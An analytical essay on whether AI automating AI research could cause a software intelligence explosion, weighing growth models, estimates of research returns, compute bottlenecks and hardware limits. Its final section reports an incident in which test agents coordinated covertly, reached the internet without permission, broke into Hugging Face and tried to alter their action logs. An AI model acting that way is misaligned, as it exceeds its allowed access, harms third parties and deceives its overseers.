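The version closest to Premise 5 is the "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* treats this as plausible once AI can do all AI research. A better program can be used almost immediately, unlike a better chip.

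### Four test cases

A compiler that compiles itself looks like a perfect example of self-improving software. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates, so it can process its own source code. Suppose they add a step that makes every compiled program run 20% faster:

1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The resulting compiler produces faster programs, but it still runs at the old speed because the old compiler built it.
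2. The new compiler translates the same source code again. Now the compiler itself also runs 20% faster.
3. A third round produces the same compiler as the second.

Making a compiler faster gives a one-time gain. The compiler's output depends on its source code, not its speed, so somebody has to think of the next improvement. An AI that ran faster on better software would also gain only once unless it used the extra speed to find further improvements.

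AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so its 1% cut in Gemini's training time feeds back into its own development. But that cut saves less than a day of a 90-day training run. Even if AI eliminated all the time spent on the routine that AlphaEvolve sped up, it would save only about another 4%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a low ceiling. If a routine already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. They expect AI to improve some parts of AI development far more than others, which could produce growth spurts that stall once the easy parts can't be improved much further. For the loop to continue, each new version of Gemini would have to find savings elsewhere.

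The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, comes closer to recursion. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions, tests the new versions on programming tasks, and keeps a collection of versions to build on. Its score on a set of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. A version that is better at programming can also be better at editing itself, so one improvement can lead to another. But the language model inside the agent stayed the same. Ord expects some gains from this general type of loop, in which a fixed model keeps redesigning the software around it, but he thinks the process would soon level off because the tools are only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

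The new operating system in the original claim would improve the AI the least. A language model's abilities come from its parameters, which stay the same whichever operating system the computer uses. A more efficient system could free some computer time for training. If the old one used 3% of a training computer's time, eliminating that overhead would give a one-time training speedup of about 3%.

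Recursive self-improvement therefore has to come mainly from better training methods, better data and more efficient ways of running models. Each improvement can help produce the next, but whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to make.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Chan and colleagues adapt a model that economists use to relate research effort to technological progress. Let A stand for the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by efficiency, so that when A doubles, AI can do the same work with half the computing. Let E be the amount of research effort. Progress per unit of time is then

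dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If the AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E and dividing by A gives the growth rate (θ absorbs the constant of proportion):

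g = θA^(λ−β)

Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. Software progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though every improvement still adds researchers. The table sets β at 1 and assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| λ (equal to r here) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
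| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

In the last row, the lengths form the series 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + …, which adds up to 3.4, so an infinite number of doublings would take about 3.4 years. Yudkowsky's 1996 sum worked the same way, and Hanson's objection amounts to saying that r could be below 1.

No real process reaches infinity, so the model must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The model also fails for a huge workforce, because it implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress instantly, even though some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

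### Estimates of r

The estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. It compares growth in research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with improvements in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

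The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress could fade in either one.

Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. On these figures, progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, and by then a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

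With the same figures, the model's curve heads for infinity at 19 months. The tenfold speed-up comes only two months before that point, which the model can't reach, and this is a reason to distrust the speed-up's exact timing. The forecast can still be useful because, as Ord points out, a curve that heads for infinity can describe a real process well for most of its course and then fail near the end.

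The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their combined progress, but such models normally assume some duplicated effort and a λ of at most 1. The last row of the table above has the same problem. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, because the speed of the result depends on λ and β separately, even though its direction depends only on r.

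Faster software progress also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, if computing power stopped growing, making software progress ten times as fast would make overall AI progress about five times as fast.

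Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing since 2022. Their figures imply that computing grew about 3.7 times a year and staff about 2.3 times, while training became three times as efficient each year. They give computing two-thirds of the weight, which puts r at about 0.96. The choice of effort measure can therefore move r from well above 1 to just below it.

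Neither measure is good. Counting papers on language models leaves out useful ideas from other fields. For example, today's language models use a type of connection that researchers developed for computer vision. Counting one company's staff and computing leaves out universities. Effort there has probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

Other problems could make estimates of r too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that the data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some software improvements work well only with very large amounts of computing power. The estimates may therefore be too high for a world in which only the software improves. But they may be too low because they mostly ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools.

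There is also no agreed way to count intelligence as research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would contribute very little to AI research. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of average ones can, improvements in ability are worth more than the simple model allows. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also put all of their estimates below 1.

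I would not take any single value of r from this evidence.

 Taken together, the estimates make accelerating progress after full automation plausible, and they make fading progress plausible too.

### How long one round takes

In the growth equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Real AI development goes in rounds, since someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it decides whether growth can head for infinity at all. (He also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β. Both versions exceed 1 in the same cases.)

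If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any fixed period. Each round adds a finite amount, so AI can't improve infinitely by a fixed date, however large the improvements become. But if the rounds shorten quickly enough, as in Yudkowsky's series, even a small fixed improvement in each round would add up to infinity by a fixed date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten rounds of improvement without limit. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so the improvements they can produce soon run out.

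The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. By the end of the 17 months in their example, software would be doubling in quality about every two weeks. If all the improvement came from new three-month training runs, each run would have to make the software about a hundred times better. Developers might avoid this by repeatedly improving the same model without retraining it from the start, or by making training much quicker. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it's unclear how far either can go.

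Ord describes a more likely course for a strong feedback loop, in which progress first accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get much shorter, progress may settle at a steady rate far higher than today's. Later it levels off as the AI approaches some limit. Its training data or basic design could impose that limit long before the AI reaches the limits of intelligence itself.

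This undermines the idea of unlimited improvement, but it leaves room for an intelligence explosion, meaning years of progress in months. Ord's analysis is also a reason to be cautious about early measurements. If an AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but it would never reach infinity by continuing that pattern.

### How much AI research AI now does

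In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

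Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, but none was at AL5. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that the company didn't find full autonomy in any part of the work it measured.

The rise is striking, but Anthropic measured it using its own internal records, such as Slack messages, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude completed its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would get done only 1.35 times as fast (Amdahl's law). The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

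Other measures show that AI is rapidly improving at research but still has clear weaknesses. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. An automated system has also produced ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, although workshops can have lower standards than main conferences. Yet Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

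OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the models useful, but not how much more research they did as a result. The share may also have been tiny at the start.

The effect of all this on the pace of AI progress is harder to estimate. Anthropic's technical staff estimated in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But the company calculated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough to double the pace, and finds it hard to believe that a fortyfold gain would only do the same.

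If five is right and the staff's fourfold estimate is accurate, Anthropic is already close to doubling its pace, but it has a long way to go if forty is right. Self-reported gains have been unreliable, though, and the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in so many ways. They ask instead whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The loop then works like this:

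1. Researchers make AI training 1% more efficient.
2. This has about the same effect as 1% more computing for training, which raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. The better model makes AI research more productive.
4. The extra research makes training more efficient again.

The loop sustains itself only if step 3 returns at least the 1% that went in, so each full point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

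To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. Early studies didn't clearly show that models of the older generation made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as the Anthropic survey suggests, each of the 16 points added about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. At 9%, the 1% gain in step 1 returns only about 0.6%, and every trip round the loop adds less than the one before.

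The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, so the loop may be even weaker. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. Engineering is also just one part of AI research, so a large gain for engineers produces a smaller gain for research as a whole.

However, the 15% threshold is very uncertain. It assumes that AI software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. But OpenAI has rapidly expanded its use of coding models, so research effort may also have grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold.

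The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Early gains in ability did little for research, since a model that can't finish a task saves little time, and recent gains have probably done more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop isn't strong enough yet but could be soon. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

Forecasts about the loop often concern different stages of it. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing (computing power adjusted for better software) would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. The first forecast is about acceleration and the second is about automation, so both could be reasonable.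 *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing data are too thin to forecast the course of automated AI research, and that an extreme scenario might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities, which Cunningham and colleagues think is the more likely result in the near term. AI could keep getting better at tasks that a program can check quickly, such as making training cheaper, proving theorems and optimising code, while improving much more slowly at work without a clear score. Better training methods might eventually improve its other abilities too, for example by letting it learn from far fewer examples. If they didn't, an AI could become superhuman at speeding up its own code and still struggle to decide what a new operating system should do.

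## Whether more computing power would start or speed up self-improvement

The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, assume that the number of chips stays the same. A much faster computer would change that, and AI research would benefit more than most kinds of work because it uses computing to run the AI that generates ideas, run the experiments that test them, and train the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research computing went on final training runs and 90% on experiments, meaning training that didn't directly produce a released model.

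### Thinking and experiments

Suppose an AI can write a new training method in a minute, but testing it takes a week on a thousand chips. Ten times as many AI researchers would produce ten times as many ideas, but most would wait to be tested. The extra researchers would help only if they chose better experiments or learned more from small ones.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

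F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is the effective research effort. K is the computing available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI, and γ is the weight given to experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily thinking and experiments can replace each other. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

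The table shows how much research effort grows when K, L and F all start at 1 and thinking and experiments have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the AI labour | 1,000 times the AI labour | 10 times the labour and the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | 10 times |

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so ten times the labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the research effort. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double it.

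This changes how large r has to be for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r still only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than all three central estimates in the previous section. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

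### Opposite results from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing should lead a company to use 2% more computing per employee. The companies' actual response gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that AI labour could largely replace experiments.

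In their other version, Whitfill and Wu counted full-size experiments instead of raw computing. A training method that works on a small model may fail on one a thousand times larger, so researchers may need tests close to the size of the leading models. They therefore divided each company's research computing by the computing it used for training, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

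The results differ because the leading models grew so quickly. A unit of computing became cheaper, but a full-size experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. Companies were also spending a growing share of their money on computing, which means they were either buying more computing as it became cheaper or paying more for full-size experiments they couldn't do without, depending on which of the two counts.

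There is good reason to doubt the higher figure. If it came from a complete description of AI research, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed it, but doing so reversed the conclusion. Calculating computing prices differently also lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to it to be conclusive.

The lower figure stayed near or below zero in every check, but it rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, although the calculation requires measuring it. In the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year, experiments used nine times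 as much computing as final training runs. The two sources may define their categories differently, but the gap is very large.

Chan and colleagues also find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI may get better at this. But small experiments may become less informative as the leading models grow.

A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents to make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

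### One laboratory, a hundred times faster overnight

Suppose one laboratory's machines, including their memory and the connections between chips, become 100 times faster overnight, and its AI can already do all of the research. The AI would run 100 times faster, a week-long experiment would take an hour and 41 minutes, and a 90-day training run would take about 22 hours.

This is the strongest version of the original argument. Thinking and experiments speed up together, so the laboratory avoids the bottleneck that a low σ would cause. The faster machines also reduce the time needed for steps that must run in sequence, which buying more chips can't do.

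In the growth model from the previous section, the same research would take a hundredth of the time. The table uses the same three values of r and the same β of 1.

| r | First four doublings of software efficiency on today's machines | On machines 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24 and 34 months | 3.7, 5.2, 7.3 and 10.3 days |
| 1 | 12 months each | 3.7 days each |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | 3.7, 2.6, 1.8 and 1.3 days |

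The faster machines change the pace in every row, but they don't make a fading process accelerate. With r at 0.5, each doubling still takes longer than the last, and progress would return to its old pace after about 2.4 years.

By then, though, the software would be 10,000 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken about 240 years on the old machines. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much. If it can, self-improvement would transform AI even if it gradually slowed down, so a defender of the original claim can predict dramatic change without assuming that r is above 1.

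A hundred times as many chips at the old speed would achieve less than chips a hundred times as fast. With λ at 0.5, as in the top row, a hundred times as many AI researchers would make progress only ten times as fast, because they would duplicate one another's work.

More computing might also *start* the loop by making the AI more capable. The laboratory could keep its 90-day training runs and use 100 times as much computing in each. By the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, this would raise the next model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 30 points, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The new model might therefore be able to do research that today's models can't.

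*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A faster machine directly raises only the productivity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the output AI gets from each unit of computing and the share of research tasks it can do at all. One way to use extra speed to increase that share is to train a larger model.

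But if the laboratory trains models with 100 times as much computing, each full-size experiment also needs 100 times as much, so the laboratory can run no more of them than before. The 30-point figure also depends on the past relationship holding far beyond today's models and on the laboratory finding enough training data.

### What the faster machines would leave unchanged

A faster computer would solve only part of the problem of finding that data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. A faster machine would use up the existing supply sooner. In mathematics and programming, models can attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, so extra speed helps a great deal. In biology, AI may have to wait for laboratory work that a faster computer can't speed up, such as growing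 cells.

People's decisions would also take as long as before. The thought experiment assumed that AI does all the research, but Claude led only 26% of the work at Anthropic in August. If people's decisions took 10% of a project's time, machines 100 times faster would make the whole project only about nine times faster. Even if decisions took just 1%, the project would be only about 50 times faster. The laboratory could let the AI decide more, but it would have to trust the AI's judgement, and faster chips don't provide that trust.

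Improvements would also keep getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues write that many people have seen agents quickly reach diminishing returns when working alone on an algorithm. Agents on a faster machine would reach that point sooner.

The laboratory may also be unable to make good use of so many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many of them OpenAI could run if its models were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. The company can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Machines 100 times faster would raise the estimate to two billion.

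Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models go wrong with numbers like these because they set no limit on how fast research could progress with enough researchers. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before building on it.

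Trammell adds that trying every possible model wouldn't help either. If a model had ten trillion parameters, each set to 0 or 1, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a building large enough to store every version.

Experiments therefore have to run in sequence, each using the results of earlier ones. The overnight speed-up would ease this part of the problem by shortening every experiment.

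More computing power wouldn't solve the problem of coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Even the 16 agents in Carlini's compiler project got in one another's way. Unlike people, new copies of an AI researcher start with everything the others know and can share their records instantly. But identical copies also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

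He calls the tools and methods for dividing and combining research "parallelization technology", and whether an explosion happens depends partly on how fast they improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts still hold.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
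- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He says hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. The argument is a reason for the laboratory in the thought experiment to run the same number of researchers faster instead of running more.

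### Chips, factories and power

No laboratory will get machines that are 100 times faster overnight. Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Somebody has to design the chips, build the factories that make them, and supply the data centres with power.

The computing power available for AI has already grown enormously, though more slowly than in the thought experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, or about a hundredfold every three years. AI progressed quickly over that period, but without runaway self-improvement. This is only weak evidence about the future, because for most of that time AI could do almost none of the research, and much of the increase came from using more chips instead of faster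 ones.

The growth may also slow. Opposition from local residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies pay for much of their expansion with investors' money, and Cunningham and colleagues say the wider economy may not grow fast enough to keep supporting it.

AI could help remove these limits. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several areas of research that help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip research, and better chips speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every area. Together, these feedback loops can overcome diminishing returns even when research in a single area would slow down on its own.

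In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the research in other areas. They find that tasks AI can't yet do wouldn't prevent this, provided automation advances fast enough. But most economists are sceptical at best about explosive growth, according to *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast episode in which Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the model, discusses it.

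Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating without help from the others:

| Loop | Chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | about 50% |
| AI improves chip technology | about 65% |
| AI increases chip production | about 80% |

These are judgements, not measurements, and they don't independently support the simulation because they draw on mathematical work by two of the same economists. The simulation's infinite growth can't be taken literally. Ord's argument about minimum times applies even more strongly to chip factories than to software, since each round of improvement includes construction.

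Still, the reply answers part of the objection. Slow hardware wouldn't necessarily stop self-improvement, because AI could gradually produce the faster machines that the original argument assumes. But a loop that includes hardware would take years rather than the promised hours, and it would need good code as well as builders, power companies and investors willing to cooperate.

### What is at stake if the loop runs

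Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think a rapid feedback loop could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but they also describe three risks.

One risk is that AI would advance faster than society could adapt. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Political leaders would also have to decide faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led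 to a much riskier course.

People could also lose control of the research. If AI did nearly all of it, people would have fewer chances to notice a fault and might lose the expertise to correct it. An AI with the wrong goals could then pass them on to its successors. OpenAI had a warning in July 2026, when it gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. Agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

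The last risk concerns power. Courts, rival companies and other governments can restrain an organisation only while it can't vastly outthink them. A country with a small lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and a rival that feared this might threaten or attack first. A few people with secret access to the best AI could also gain power over institutions, for example by using it to persuade important officials very effectively.

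Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the effects might be milder. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman at everything else, which would give society time to respond. It could also speed up research into AI safety. In areas where defence is easier than attack, better AI could make the world more stable. If the technology spread quickly to other companies and countries, no single group would keep a large advantage. Even an AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much, because somebody would still have to run physical experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations.
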